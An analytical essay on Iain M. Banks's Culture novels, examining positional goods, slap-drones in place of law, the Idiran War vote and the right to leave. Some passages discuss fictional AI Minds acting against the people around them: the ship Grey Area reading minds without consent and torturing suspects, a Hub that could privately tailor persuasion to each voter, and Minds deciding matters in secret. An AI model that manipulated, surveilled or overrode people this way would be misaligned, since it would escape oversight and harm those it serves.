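The historian's argument is stronger for living space. Banks thinks the matter in one Earth could make 1,500 Orbitals. At 50 billion people to an Orbital, the Culture's thirty trillion citizens would need 600 of these, which would take 40 per cent of the planet's mass.

People would not be cramped either. A full Orbital has twenty times the surface area of the Earth, or about ten billion square kilometres, and about a quarter of it is land. With 50 billion people, that is five hectares of land each, roughly seven football pitches. The Earth had about half as much per person, using Banks's 1994 figure of six billion people. This is consistent with his statement that the Culture would consider the Earth over-crowded by a factor of about two.

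The builders could also leave the planets alone, as Banks says they prefer to. Astronomers estimate that the Kuiper belt, the ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, has about 2 per cent of the Earth's mass. That is enough to build thirty Orbitals, and twenty solar systems like ours would provide enough for everyone. The galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars. All this depends on the impossible material that holds the Orbitals together, but if the Culture has that, it is hard to imagine it running out of land.

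Particular places, however, cannot be duplicated. One of Farrell's commenters, thinking of similar machines in other novels, pointed out that no machine could build unlimited flats on Park Lane or produce more Mount Everests. An Orbital's designers could raise a second mountain just as high, but it would not be the one that people had been climbing for a thousand years. The quarrel over the cable cars was about a particular stretch of wilderness, so five hectares somewhere else would not have settled it.

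### What a factory can't copy

The economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), because their value depends on other people not having them. He argued that economic growth can't provide them for everyone and may make the competition for them worse. The Culture is an extreme case, since each new Orbital provides homes for another 50 billion people but also increases the number who might want to hear Ziller.

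A bigger bowl would have eased the shortage of seats, but high rank stays scarce because not everyone can come first. The Minds also can't restore a lost reputation, which is why blackmail works on Gurgeh, or provide a particular person's company, as he finds when Yay turns him down.

People in the Culture keep original objects even though perfect copies are available, because they care about an object's history. Gurgeh's home-made cannon is one example. Banks mentions in his essay that families often hand down an aircraft through several generations, although anyone could have a new one. He gives this as evidence that the Culture builds things to last, but it also suggests that families value an inherited aircraft in a way they wouldn't value a new one.

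A private starship is a stranger example. Banks calls it "something of a status-symbol for the determined megalomaniac" and says most people consider it wasteful. The ship has no Mind, so its owner can command it, which nobody can do with an ordinary Culture ship. Owning one is a rare distinction, though most of the neighbours think it is in bad taste. The Culture has the materials to build these ships and could probably supply everyone who wanted one, but they would lose their status if everyone had one.

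Places in Contact are scarce for a different reason. The Culture could build more ships and fill them with volunteers, but the ships don't need a crew, and there is only so much for people to do on other worlds. In *Excession*, Ulver Seich, a talented and rather spoilt young woman, eagerly accepts work from Special Circumstances, even though she has to let it alter her looks to resemble a man's former lover. People on Masaq' make similar concessions to get concert tickets.

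The Minds may have scarce positions of their own. *Dear Iain Banks 2* asks how the Culture decides which Minds get to run the limited number of Orbitals. *Look to Windward* provides one answer. As The New Atlantis recounts, a Mind that has decided to destroy itself first makes sure that a successor it has chosen will look after its Orbital. This resembles a monarch arranging the succession, or perhaps a surgeon arranging for a patient's care. It doesn't suggest that the Orbital's fifty billion residents chose the successor.

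### The urge not to feel useless

According to the same appendix to *Consider Phlebas*, the urge not to feel useless is the one desire that sends the Culture abroad in search of other people's problems. The critic at Lawyers, Guns & Money considers this the most important observation in all the stories. She finds the Culture's good works neurotic and self-flattering, but thinks Banks was on the Culture's side.

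Few citizens can take part in person, since Contact is small, but Banks says in the essay that its good works let the others "feel vicariously useful". He also revises the account given by the novel's historian, who says that people and machines share the urge to feel useful. In the essay, a desire for experience largely replaces that urge in the AIs. The need to feel useful is therefore mainly human, even though the Minds do most of the useful work.

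Yudkowsky thinks this can't work. He argues that if the Minds could do the good works better and faster, people who join in have only "cute little roles" that exist to give them a purpose. He adds that relieving suffering can't give life a lasting meaning, because one day there may be no one left to help. In his view, life in the Culture needs to change unless it is good enough without further justification.

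Banks has an answer to the first point, at least for art and sport. When Ziller asks the Hub why he should compose if a Mind can imitate him perfectly, the Hub compares him to a climber. People spend days struggling up a mountain and find others at the top who have come by aircraft for a picnic. The climbers could have flown too if they had only wanted the view, but they wanted the effort of the climb.

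This argument works better for Ziller than for Contact. A climber who takes the slow way up harms nobody, but if an agent is worse at preventing a war than a Mind would have been, other people die so that she can have a sense of purpose. Contact can justify using her only if she does something the machines can't do as well. This may sometimes be true. Gurgeh's victory humiliated the Empire of Azad partly because he was flesh and blood, whereas a Mind's victory might have proved only that it was a better computer.

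Yudkowsky is also right that people who live pleasantly and hurt nobody don't have to justify their lives to the rest of the galaxy. But they may still feel useless, and telling them that their lives are worthwhile in themselves won't necessarily change that. Part of the remedy is more ordinary than either he or the historian suggests. People can be useful to one another as friends and parents, however clever the machines become. The botanist wanted someone to walk with, so the diver was useful to her even though a Mind knew more about plants. This doesn't satisfy everyone, as Ulver Seich's decision to leave home shows.

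### Losing without going hungry

Crooked Timber's discussion began with a panel at a science fiction convention in Toronto. The panelists more or less agreed that if material goods became free, people would compete for social status instead. Farrell, a political scientist, thought that Hirsch would agree, as would Thorstein Veblen, who described in 1899 how the rich buy useless things to show that they can afford them. Farrell thought people were dissatisfied by nature and would find something else to squabble about.

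He also thought that economists would have little to say about such a society. They like goods they can measure and divide, and friendship can't be measured or divided. Half a friendship isn't worth half as much as a whole one, and people who pay for a friend don't really get one. On Masaq', a ticket holder can get somebody who can't stand him to have dinner with him, but he can't make her enjoy it. Still, people there evidently agreed on what a seat was worth, so an economist could have studied what they traded for one, even if she had missed what was sad about those trades.

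Banks gave Roberts a reason to doubt that status would take over. He said people in the Culture don't make art to prove their brilliance to peers or possible lovers, because they know almost any Mind could outdo them. The Minds' superiority ought to reduce human rivalry somewhat, since no human can be the best at anything. But runners on Earth still want to beat each other even though cars are faster. Gurgeh knows a Mind could beat him, and he still cheats to get a win that no human player has achieved.

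Ziller is also an awkward case for Banks. He is a professional in everything but pay, and people compete fiercely to hear him, but he comes from outside the Culture. Norman observes that art within the Culture seems to have become part of everyday life, while the notable works appear on its margins. If so, the Culture may have reduced rivalry among its own artists partly by bringing in a famous one from elsewhere.

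A better answer to Farrell is that losing does much less harm there. On Earth, people compete for rank because they enjoy it and because it brings other things, such as a house near a good school, so someone who loses the contest may lose the house too. In Azad, a player can lose his career or his body. On Masaq', a person who fails to get a ticket still has the same house and dinner, and can listen to the symphony at home.

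There is evidence that rank can hurt people even when they aren't poor. Michael Marmot and his colleagues followed thousands of male civil servants in London from the late 1960s and found that men in the lowest grade died at about three times the rate of men in the highest. Nearly all of them had secure jobs, and smoking and other known risks explained only part of the difference. But men in the lower grades also had less money and less control over their work. The Culture has abolished salaries and bosses, so it isn't clear how much of the harm would remain.

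People there can also choose among many contests. Someone who is hopeless at games can take up gliding, or forge cannon. But they can't all have a large audience, because each hour of attention that one person receives is an hour that somebody else has given. A commenter on Farrell's post suggested that machines could provide the missing attention by attending to millions of people at once. Another objected that a machine's attention would mean nothing if someone had programmed it to be interested. A Hub is conscious and can find people dull, so its interest may well be sincere. But it can talk to everyone on the Orbital, so having its attention doesn't make anyone special.

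Losing a reputation matters more than missing a concert. If the drone had shown people the recording, Gurgeh would have kept his house on Chiark and everything in it, but his friends would have thought of him as a cheat. He spent years away from home and risked his life to prevent that.

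## Slap-drones and social disapproval in place of law

Gurgeh had good reason to fear exposure, because the Culture relies on reputation for much of what police and courts do elsewhere. Banks writes in his essay that the Culture has no laws, only "agreed-on forms of behaviour", or manners. Some of these cover things that a government on Earth would regulate. Individual Plates, for instance, have guidelines on how much air travel is appropriate.

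### From snubs to slap-drones

People in the Culture may stop speaking to someone who behaves badly and no longer invite him to parties. They may also anonymously publish sarcastic articles and stories about him on the information network. Banks calls these the normal ways of enforcing manners.

The anonymous articles are more troubling than the social exclusion, which people on Earth also practise. Suppose a woman moves to a new Plate and flies every day, as she did at home, where nobody minded. She may first learn about the local guideline on flying from a satire about herself. If it gets the facts wrong, she can publish a reply, but she may never find out who wrote it. Human Iterations' *A Few Notes On The Culture & Anarchism*, a critique by an anarchist who mostly admires the books, complains that Culture citizens are too comfortable with this sort of casual cruelty. The complaint is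 reasonable, because the Culture relies on mockery to keep order and so can hardly discourage it.

If parents mistreat a child, including by depriving it of education, other people may supervise its upbringing. According to Banks, people close to the family step in, usually with the help of the ship or Hub, after a small vote among those concerned.

He gives no such procedure for violence. The worst crime is murder, which he defines as irretrievable brain-death or, for an AI, total loss of personality. The murderer gets an offer of treatment and a slap-drone, which follows them for the rest of their life "to make sure they never murder again". People who are violent but haven't killed anyone get milder versions, which he doesn't describe.

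The murderer can presumably refuse the treatment but not the drone, which Heath says the Culture assigns without the person's consent. This is hard to reconcile with Banks's remark, elsewhere in the essay, that "nothing in the Culture is compulsory". Because people in the Culture live so long, someone who kills at thirty can expect the drone to follow them for more than three centuries.

Banks doesn't explain in the essay who would want to be a slap-drone. Alan Jacobs, in The New Atlantis, describes a slap-drone as a small sentient robot, which would make it a citizen who might prefer to do something else. Perhaps drones volunteer and work in shifts. Heath calls them "semi-intelligent", which would make the job less of an imposition, but a slap-drone needs some judgement to tell an attempted strangling from one acted in a play.

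### Why there are few murderers

Gurgeh tells Hamin that the Culture has almost no crime, and the essay makes this fairly plausible. Hardly anyone steals when everyone can have what they want, and theft is a large part of crime on Earth. In 2019 the FBI counted about 6.9 million property crimes in the United States and 1.2 million violent ones.

The Culture reduces some other causes of violence too. Nobody has to keep living with someone they hate because they can't afford to leave. Culture bodies also recover from wounds that would kill us, so fewer attacks become murders. Jacobs adds that people whose glands can produce any mood on demand will find it hard to make a habit of rage.

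Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. The terminals make it hard to get away with a crime, so they may well prevent more murders than the slap-drones do.

But even a very low murder rate would keep many slap-drones busy. Japan, one of the safest countries on Earth, has about two murders a year for every million people. At that rate, the fifty billion people of Masaq' would commit 100,000 murders a year. If their rate were a thousand times lower, they would still commit a hundred a year. With each murderer under supervision for about three hundred years, some 30,000 people on the Orbital would have slap-drones at any one time.

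Plenty doesn't remove pride either, as Gurgeh's cheating shows. Relying on reputation also creates an opportunity for blackmailers. Mawhrin-Skel's blackmail of Gurgeh would be a crime in most countries, but Gurgeh has no police to go to, and asking his neighbours for help would mean telling them about the cheating.

### Games for would-be tyrants

According to Banks, one of the few rules the Culture follows at all strictly is that the more people want power, the less access to it they should have. The Culture still has some megalomaniacs, but it usually manages to divert them into very complicated games. Some of these games occupy whole Orbitals, but most take place in virtual reality. At the deepest level, players can forget that the real world exists, and returning to it takes sustained effort. Someone could spend decades as emperor there without harming anyone, provided that none of the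 subjects were conscious. Banks doesn't raise this condition in the essay, but in *Surface Detail* the victims of virtual hells do suffer.

Vector argues that games in Banks's fiction discipline people in ways that enable as well as restrain them. Its example is Djan Seriy Anaplian, the princess turned Culture agent in *Matter*, whose training includes experiences that seem like games but are also "lessons and evaluations". A game for megalomaniacs could similarly keep the player busy while showing whoever runs it what the player would do with real power.

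If games aren't enough for a would-be tyrant, he can take a private starship and look for a backward planet to rule, though Contact may follow him and stop him from doing harm. He can also leave the Culture for a society that rewards ambition, but he loses access to Culture technology, and Contact makes sure he doesn't start with too great an advantage over the locals. Contact itself employs a few such people, especially in Special Circumstances. Defective AIs get a comparable choice between redesign, a more limited role and exile. The Culture treats would-be tyrants much as it treats murderers, letting them live as they like but stopping them from doing harm.

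### Lededje and Veppers

In *Surface Detail*, a Culture ship assigns a slap-drone to a woman who hasn't killed anyone. Lededje Y'breq is the property of Joiler Veppers, the richest man in a society called the Sichultian Enablement. Jack Deighton's *Surface Detail by Iain M Banks* (2011) describes her as an "Intagliate", whose tattoos mark her indenture down to her cells. According to Some Fool Blog (2011), Veppers acquired her by betraying his oldest friend, her father. He has raped her repeatedly. When she tries to escape and bites off the tip of his nose, he kills her.

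Neither of them knows that she has a neural lace in her head, a Culture device that records her mind. It sends the recording to a Culture ship thousands of light-years away, where she wakes up and receives a new body. She wants to go home and kill Veppers. The ship's Mind won't stop her from going home, but it assigns a slap-drone to go with her and make sure she doesn't kill him.

Lededje is given a slap-drone before she has killed anyone, whereas the one in the essay follows a murderer to prevent a second murder. The evidence against her is that she wants to kill Veppers, which is plausible given what he did. Judges on Earth can also act before anyone gets hurt, by ordering a person to stay away from someone they have threatened, but that person can usually contest the order in court and appeal if they lose. Lededje gets no hearing, and the Mind that thinks she is dangerous also decides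 what to do about it. She could perhaps have proposed a vote, since anyone in the Culture may propose one on anything, but she had only just arrived and would have had to ask voters to let her kill a man.

Lededje instead finds another ship. The *Falling Outside the Normal Moral Constraints*, a warship with few scruples, takes her to Sichult without the drone. Another Culture agent, Yime Nsokyi, sets off after them to prevent her from killing Veppers. Lededje reaches him anyway, and he dies in the confrontation. She therefore has a sort of appeal, since she can look for a Mind that disagrees with the first. But a man's life then depends on which ships she happens to meet, and a court order would have little force if people could escape it by changing ships.

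The drone also protects Veppers, who murdered Lededje, from her revenge. If he had been a Culture citizen, he would have had a slap-drone for life, and Lededje could have lived safely without killing him. But he lives under Sichultian rule, and Some Fool Blog notes that the Culture is careful about imposing its values on other civilisations. The Culture can restrain Lededje because she is aboard its ship, but restraining Veppers would mean interfering in his society.

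Some Fool Blog also describes Sichult as a place where people believe in punishment. Lededje wants Veppers punished for what he did, but a slap-drone would only prevent further crimes. Under Banks's definition, Veppers may not even have murdered her. Her brain died, but the Culture retrieved her mind, which he didn't know was possible. If murder requires an irretrievable death, the same attack is murder or a lesser crime depending on whether someone has secretly copied the victim's mind.

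### The Grey Area

A drone could hardly restrain a starship, so ships mostly restrain one another by disapproval. Damnjanović quotes a passage from *Excession* in which the ship *Fate Amenable to Change* has found a mysterious object and other Minds strongly advise it not to go closer. In theory the ship is free to ignore them, but in practice it has to defer to Minds with better judgement.

Another ship in the novel, the *Grey Area*, ignores this kind of pressure. According to Fandom's *Grey Area*, the ship reads people's minds without their consent, using effectors, devices that can manipulate a machine or a brain from a distance. It looks for people who have committed torture and genocide, and punishes them. Early in the novel, an old man who took part in a genocide dies after the ship gives him nightmares in which he is one of the victims. The ship has no crew and has filled its interior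 with instruments of torture, as a museum of pain.

Other ships call the *Grey Area* "Meatfucker" because, according to TV Tropes, Minds regard tampering with organic brains much as people regard bestiality. The taboo also has a practical reason. A Mind can outthink people and watch nearly everything they do, so their thoughts are almost the only thing they can keep from it. According to a passage in *Look to Windward*, if the Culture had written laws, the privacy of thought would be the first.

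Human Iterations considers the *Grey Area* the only sufficiently anarchist character in the novels. The essay points out that the ship also uses its powers to repair relationships and help people overcome trauma, and argues that the Culture's hostility to mind-reading goes with its tolerance of secrecy and manipulation. Helping people would be a good defence if the ship asked permission, since a person with a trauma might well agree to let a Mind look at it as treatment.

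The killings are much harder to defend. The ship can presumably be surer of someone's guilt than any jury, since it can read their memories. But it still has to decide what a guilty person deserves, and it chooses torture without consulting anyone. If the old man was still capable of killing, a slap-drone would have stopped him without hurting him.

A human citizen who tortured someone to death would have a slap-drone for life. The *Grey Area* loses its friends and reputation but keeps its engines and effectors. This may be partly because its victims are outsiders, and the Culture often tolerates dirty work abroad, and partly because stopping a determined warship or Contact ship could mean a battle. In either case, the Culture has milder means to control a starship than to control a violent human, although the starship can do far more damage.

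### What the Minds can see

The taboo protects thoughts, but Minds can still observe what people do. Jacobs writes that the Mind of a ship or Orbital monitors every inhabitant to make sure they are content. People can tell it to stop listening to their conversations, and it seems to obey, at least for a while, but they have to trust that it has. Boris the Brave's *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025), which deliberately reads the books against their obvious meaning, calls the Culture a surveillance state. It warns that most of the novels adopt the views of Culture members, so readers shouldn't accept general claims about the society unless events in the books confirm them.

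By that standard, the taboo on mind-reading does fairly well. In *Look to Windward*, the Chelgrians send an agent, Quilan, to destroy the Hub of Masaq'. Wrong Questions' *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013) reports that success would kill about five billion people, a tenth of the inhabitants. The plotters make Quilan forget the purpose of his mission until he is well into it, in case someone reads his mind. They evidently didn't trust the taboo completely, but they trusted it enough to send him, since a Hub that routinely searched visitors' brains would at least have noticed that something was missing. A government on Earth that could prevent five billion deaths by scanning travellers' minds would almost certainly do so.

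Privacy of behaviour has less support. Human Iterations argues that it is good that anyone in the Culture can record and share anything, because this makes violence very hard to get away with. The argument would be strong if everyone could watch everyone else equally, but an Orbital's Hub can see far more of the citizens' lives than they can see of the Hub's. They depend on its good manners not to use what it knows to damage someone's reputation.

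### Heath's claim

The philosopher Heath argues that slap-drones make the criminal justice system unnecessary because they reduce reoffending to zero and the prospect of lifelong supervision deters others from committing serious crimes. This removes one of the state's central functions, which helps explain how the Culture can be anarchist. Damnjanović quotes Heath on the drones' efficiency and concludes that the Culture has "no apparatus of coercion".

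Heath calls the idea an "absolutely plausible extrapolation" from the electronic ankle bracelets that courts already use. There is some evidence that bracelets reduce reoffending. In Argentina, the economists Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that about 13 per cent of offenders who had worn one were later rearrested, compared with 22 per cent of those who had gone to prison. A slap-drone ought to do much better, because it can physically stop an attack, while a bracelet can only report where the wearer is.

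But a criminal justice system has to do more than prevent a second murder. Before anyone can assign a drone, they have to find out who killed the victim and whether it was murder, an accident or self-defence. Surveillance will often show who did it, but it won't always show what the killer intended, and nobody is supposed to read the killer's thoughts. Someone must therefore judge these cases, presumably a Mind. If so, the Culture still performs this function of the state, but through machines.

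The sociologist Max Weber called a rule a convention if people who break it meet with general disapproval, and law if a group of people has the job of enforcing it by coercion. By this definition, rules enforced only by snubs and sarcastic articles are conventions. The ban on murder is law, though unwritten, because drones use force if necessary to uphold it. Damnjanović's conclusion can't be right as it stands, because a slap-drone is itself an instrument of coercion.

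Written law also protects the people it restrains. They can learn the rules in advance, hear the accusation, answer it before someone impartial and appeal to a higher court if there are mistakes. Everyone in the Culture knows that murder is wrong, so the lack of a statute hardly matters in murder cases. It matters more for the milder measures against violence, because Banks doesn't explain how violent someone must be to receive one or how long it lasts. A man who has been in two fights can't know whether a third will bring him a drone.

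### In defence of the slap-drone

Banks could reply that these safeguards exist because punishment on Earth is so destructive. A prison keeps someone from attacking people, but it also takes away his home, his work and most of his time with his family, and it often exposes him to violence. A slap-drone inflicts no pain and, by Banks's account, only follows the murderer and stops him from killing again. He can still travel, fall in love and take up gliding. If the Culture mistakenly assigns a drone to an innocent man, the drone only stops him from committing a murder he was never going to commit.

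This is a strong defence, and most prisoners would surely accept the exchange, but it understates the harm to the innocent man. The drone marks him as a killer to everyone he meets, so he will get few invitations, and it watches him for the rest of his life. A drone that kept out of sight would be kinder but would deter other people less.

The Culture could abolish murder by giving every citizen a slap-drone. It has the materials and probably the volunteers, but it doesn't do this. People there evidently think that having a drone follow them around would be a serious loss of freedom, even if they never meant to hurt anyone.

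In that case, a suspected murderer ought to have a chance to argue his case before he gets a slap-drone. Hearings would place almost no burden on the Culture. If Masaq' had a hundred murders a year and drew a hundred jurors for each from its fifty billion inhabitants, a citizen's chance of serving in any one year would be one in five million.

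## The vote on the Idiran War and the right to leave

The Culture already votes on almost anything, so juries would fit in well there. According to Banks's essay, anyone may propose a ballot on any issue at any time, and each citizen, human or machine, has one vote, so a Mind's vote counts for no more than a drone's. When an issue concerns only part of a habitat, anyone who can reasonably claim to be affected may vote. This helps explain why the people of Masaq' had to vote on who should vote about the cable cars. A Hub usually carries out the result.

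This system is meant to give the least power to people who want it. Banks writes that the levers of power are "extremely widely distributed, and very short". An ambitious citizen can do little more than argue on the information network before a vote, though Banks thinks this is where one person can have the most influence.

Passengers on a starship have less say than residents of an Orbital. The ship is the Mind's body, so they can't vote to send half of it somewhere else. Banks says that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova, or more parkland on board.

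### Why the Culture fought

The largest vote in the stories was on whether to go to war with the Idiran Empire. The Culture had about 18 trillion people at the time, a figure that the fan blog *A Few Statistics on Culture* (2017) takes from *Consider Phlebas*. The Culture Wiki reports that the whole population voted directly.

The Idirans were conquering weaker species to bring them under their God. They couldn't stop without admitting that their holy war had been pointless, and they thought the Culture's intelligent machines threatened the importance of living things. But they didn't want the Culture's territory. According to the historian in the novel's appendices, the Culture relied on Contact's good works to justify its easy life, and it would have lost that justification by standing aside while the Idirans overran the societies Contact hoped to improve. It went to war "to safeguard its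 own peace of mind: no more" (quoted in SuperSummary's study guide, *Consider Phlebas*).

Peace of mind is an oddly selfish reason for war, since the historian could have mentioned the people the Idirans were conquering. A war fought for selfish reasons can still save people, but peace of mind is a poor guide to how many deaths a war is worth. Opponents of the war could also point out that nobody was invading the Culture and that it could move whole Orbitals out of danger. The Culture Wiki cites academics who call the war a moral choice because the Culture could easily have avoided it.

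The war lasted forty-eight years and one month and killed 851.4 billion people on all sides, counting machines according to how sentient they were. On average, about 48 million died each day. The Second World War killed perhaps 70 million people in six years. The fighting also destroyed 91 million ships, 14,334 Orbitals and 53 planets and large moons. The Culture never attacked the planet Idir. It took over the computer network there, which then upgraded itself into a Mind in all but name, the kind of machine the Idirans had gone to war against.

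Reactor notes that Balveda, the Culture agent in the novel, went into long-term storage after the war because she could not live with her memories of it. According to the book, she asked the Culture to wake her when it could prove statistically that the war had been justified, meaning that the Idirans' expansion would probably have killed more people than the war had. Several million others left the same instruction. The Culture woke them in 1813, and Balveda chose to die a few months later. The proof came nearly five centuries after the war began, so the people who voted on the war had to decide without it.

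Many of the people most affected by the war had no vote. In local ballots, the Culture lets everyone vote who can reasonably claim to be affected, but it didn't extend this principle to outsiders. It could hardly have polled the Idirans' subjects, and some of them might have begged it to fight. Still, a majority within the Culture chose a war that wiped out whole species elsewhere, including the Changers, the shape-shifting species of the novel's hero, Horza.

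### The Peace faction

Banks gives no percentages for the vote. "A Few Notes on the Culture" says that ships and habitats voted independently on whether to go to war, and that the minority declared itself neutral and became the Peace faction. The essay places this split just before the war, but the historian in *Consider Phlebas* dates it to 1310, seventeen years before the fighting officially began. The historian adds that other parts of the Culture broke away after a war council in 1326, so opponents of the war left in at least two groups.

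The number of people who left is hard to estimate. Banks writes that the parts still outside the Culture include millions of ships, hundreds of Orbitals and whole systems. At 50 billion people each, 360 full Orbitals would have held everyone in the wartime Culture. But the war destroyed 14,334 Orbitals, so even if some belonged to other civilisations, most Orbitals must have been far from full. If Orbitals averaged a billion people each, 500 would have held under 3 per cent of the population.

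Letting each habitat decide for itself helps the minority less than it may seem. Suppose three Orbitals, each with ten billion voters, hold separate ballots.

| Orbital | For war (billions) | Against war (billions) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 1 | Fights |
| Second | 6 | 4 | Fights |
| Third | 4 | 6 | Stays neutral |

A single binding vote would have taken all three Orbitals to war by 19 billion to 11 billion. With separate votes, nine billion people have still lost the vote where they live. Five billion of them oppose the war but live on Orbitals that are fighting it, and the other four billion support it but live on one that isn't.

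They can solve this by moving. The Culture has plenty of room, and as many as a tenth of its people may be travelling at once, so its ships could probably move nine billion people out of thirty billion in a few journeys. But Banks makes an exception for the most intense phase of the Idiran War. Anyone who turned against the war once it had become terrible may have found it hard to leave.

The departures also changed the Culture that remained. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when dissatisfied people can easily leave an organisation, it loses the members who would have complained most effectively. Once the third Orbital has left, supporters of the war outnumber opponents by three to one on the other two, up from less than two to one across all three. A proposal to offer the Idirans a compromise would then be less likely to pass. By leaving, the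 Peace faction avoided taking part in the war but lost its vote on ending it.

Much of the Peace faction never came back. Banks explains that many of its people preferred to stay outside the Culture unless the majority renounced the future use of force. In *Consider Phlebas*, Fal, a Culture citizen whose skill at prediction the Minds value, speaks of the contempt that those who left felt for those who chose to fight. Her side could have replied that fighting the Idirans helped keep the Peace faction safe.

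### Why a ship can leave

Banks thinks it is easier to break away from a government in space than on a planet, and that the Culture began this way. On a planet, a government can surround a rebellious district and starve it or send in troops. When Paris set up its own government, the Commune, in March 1871, the French army attacked from outside and had retaken the city by the end of May. But a starship or a mobile habitat has to be nearly self-sufficient, so a blockade won't starve it, and it can move away. A government could still destroy it, since life-support systems are fragile, but would then lose whatever it had hoped to get from the people on board.

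Banks also claims that, except under the most repressive governments, if the authorities kill all of a hundred rebels, there will be two or three hundred by the end of the day. He admits that governments may have crushed such rebellions before the Culture's founders succeeded, but he thinks the chance to rebel is bound to come round again. Repression has to win every time, he argues, while "the progressive elements need only triumph once". This argument is one of the clearest expressions of the progressive, optimistic outlook that *The Revolutionary Optimism of Iain M. Banks' Culture Novels* (2017) finds inspiring.

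The arithmetic supports Banks only if governments don't get better at stopping rebellions. If each rebellion has a 5 per cent chance of success, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of twenty will succeed. But if the first has a 5 per cent chance and each later one has half the chance of the one before, even an endless series has less than a 10 per cent chance of producing a success.

The victory also has to last, and the Culture protects itself by spreading out. Norman quotes passages from *Surface Detail* in which the Culture has no centre or home planet, and each General Systems Vehicle could rebuild the whole civilisation. An enemy that captured every Orbital would still have to catch all of these ships.

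Norman thinks it reasonable to suppose that the founders broke away in a Marxist workers' uprising, or at least a revolution of some kind. Banks's argument doesn't require a revolution, because the rebels only have to get out of reach of the state or company that controls them, not seize power from it. The people they leave behind may go on living under the old rulers.

Banks sums up the resulting society as "socialism within, anarchy without". People inside a habitat depend on one another and on its machines to stay alive, so he expects them to share property and look after each other. Habitats don't depend on each other in this way, and no authority can easily impose itself on them, so they deal with each other casually and as equals. He believes this will happen in the long run whatever society the settlers come from.

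Banks's argument supports the second half of the slogan much better than the first. A submarine's crew share air and food and depend on one another for their lives, but they obey a captain, partly because a mistake could drown them all, so danger can make people cooperate without making them equal. The difficulty of besieging a habitat from outside doesn't explain why the people inside would not accept a captain, and Banks needs another reason.

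### Other ways to leave

Other groups have left the Culture for reasons unrelated to war. In *Excession*, the Zetetic Elench explore the galaxy as Contact does, but they want their discoveries to change them, whereas Contact usually wants to change the people it meets. This can be dangerous, and one of their ships falls under the control of the novel's mysterious object after approaching it. The AhForgetIt Tendency, also in *Excession*, finds the Culture too serious and not devoted enough to pleasure, even though its people grow their own drug glands.

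Individual ships can drift away too. The Culture calls a Mind "Eccentric" if it has become rather odd and lives on the margins without quite leaving. Banks says the Culture "kind of fades out at the edges", so a ship can easily be only partly a member, and a group can quarrel with the majority without anyone having to decide whether it still belongs.

A ship's freedom can inconvenience its passengers. When the huge *Sleeper Service* turns Eccentric, nearly everyone living aboard, apart from people in storage, has to find another home. They can easily get one, but a vote would have done little to keep the ship as it was.

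### Leaving alone

A ship that leaves the Culture takes its home and factories with it, but a person who leaves alone for another civilisation has to give up nearly everything. Like a would-be tyrant who emigrates, that person can take no Culture technology, and Contact supervises them and may interfere later. Linter went further and gave up his Culture body's abilities as well.

These conditions exist mainly to protect the people whom the leaver joins. Suppose a retired doctor from an Orbital wants to live in a medieval village. With Culture medicine she could save its children, but she could also make herself its queen, and the villagers would have no defence against her. Contact takes away the medicine to prevent her from seizing power, so she cannot save the children either, even if she is entirely trustworthy.

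Banks mentions no such conditions for the Peace faction, which kept its ships and Orbitals. The difference makes some sense, because the faction wasn't going to live among weaker civilisations. But people who leave with a Mind can keep their way of life, while a person who leaves for a poorer civilisation has to accept poverty and illness there. Someone whose only objection is to the Culture's wars would therefore do better to join the Peace faction.

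She needs a ship to get there, and every Culture starship except a few private ones has a Mind that can decline to take her. This rarely matters, because there are so many ships that only a general agreement among the Minds could trap anyone. Lededje, for example, escaped her slap-drone by finding a more obliging ship. Emotional ties are a more common obstacle. Unlike passengers on a departing ship, who may bring their friends with them, a woman who leaves her Orbital alone may not see her friends for decades.

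The astrobiologist Charles Cockell raises a more basic problem in *Extra-Terrestrial Liberty* (2013). He warns that settlements in space could easily become tyrannies, because the people in them can't survive outside and somebody has to control the air. Banks's argument doesn't rule this out. If a habitat is hard to attack, it is hard for outsiders to rule, but it is also hard for them to rescue anyone from a tyrant inside. The residents of an Orbital can leave easily because the Hub lets them, and if it refused, they would have to hope that other Minds helped them.

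The right to leave was also no use to people who wanted to stay in their homes. In *Look to Windward*, the Hub of Masaq' tells Ziller that it used to be a warship, and that it destroyed Orbitals to keep them out of Idiran hands although some residents had refused to leave. Those residents had every opportunity to go, but they may have voted against the war or wanted no part in it.

### What the voters were told

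In a passage that SuperSummary reprints, Horza can't believe that ordinary people in the Culture really wanted to fight, "no matter how they had voted", and decides that the war must have been the Minds' idea. He hates the Culture's machines and is working for its enemies, so his opinion is poor evidence by itself. But the novel's historian, who is much more sympathetic to the Culture, says that Contact spent decades preparing popular opinion for a possible war. The public made the final decision after this preparation by the organisation that would fight the war.

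The Minds have other advantages in a debate. Residents of an Orbital get much of their information from the Hub, which can talk to millions of them at once. Before a vote, it could talk privately with each of them and choose the argument most likely to persuade that person, which no human campaigner could match. Banks doesn't mention any rule against this in the essay, though the Minds might well consider it bad manners.

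The best reply to Horza is that the Minds disagreed. Millions of ships are still outside the Culture with the Peace faction, and a Culture starship has its own Mind. If the Minds had secretly agreed on war and manipulated voters into it, so many of them are unlikely to have left in protest. Citizens could presumably hear superhuman arguments on both sides, which is better than hearing only one side.

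A single vote still made very little difference. Gurgeh complains in *The Player of Games* that "No one person can have a real effect anymore", and in a ballot of 18 trillion he is right. Norman replies that people in the Culture are free to do almost anything, but a person with that freedom can still have no influence over whether there is a war. In a local vote on a Plate with a few thousand residents, however, one persuasive person could change the result.

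The vote also left most of the war to the Minds. Voters could decide whether to fight, but they couldn't choose targets in battles that a Mind might finish before a human noticed them. Slower decisions could have gone back to the public, and anyone could have proposed a ballot on peace at any point in the forty-eight years, though *Consider Phlebas* doesn't report one. Governments on Earth also leave the details of a war to generals, but voters can replace the government, whereas Banks describes no regular election in which Culture citizens could replace a Hub.

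Some of the Minds in *Excession* make important decisions in secret, and people can't call a vote on something they don't know about. On public matters, the groups that have left the Culture may help the people who stay check what they are told. If someone on an Orbital that was fighting in the war doubted what its Hub told her about it, she could have asked a Mind in the Peace faction, as long as the two sides were still in contact.

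## The secret conspiracy of Minds in Excession

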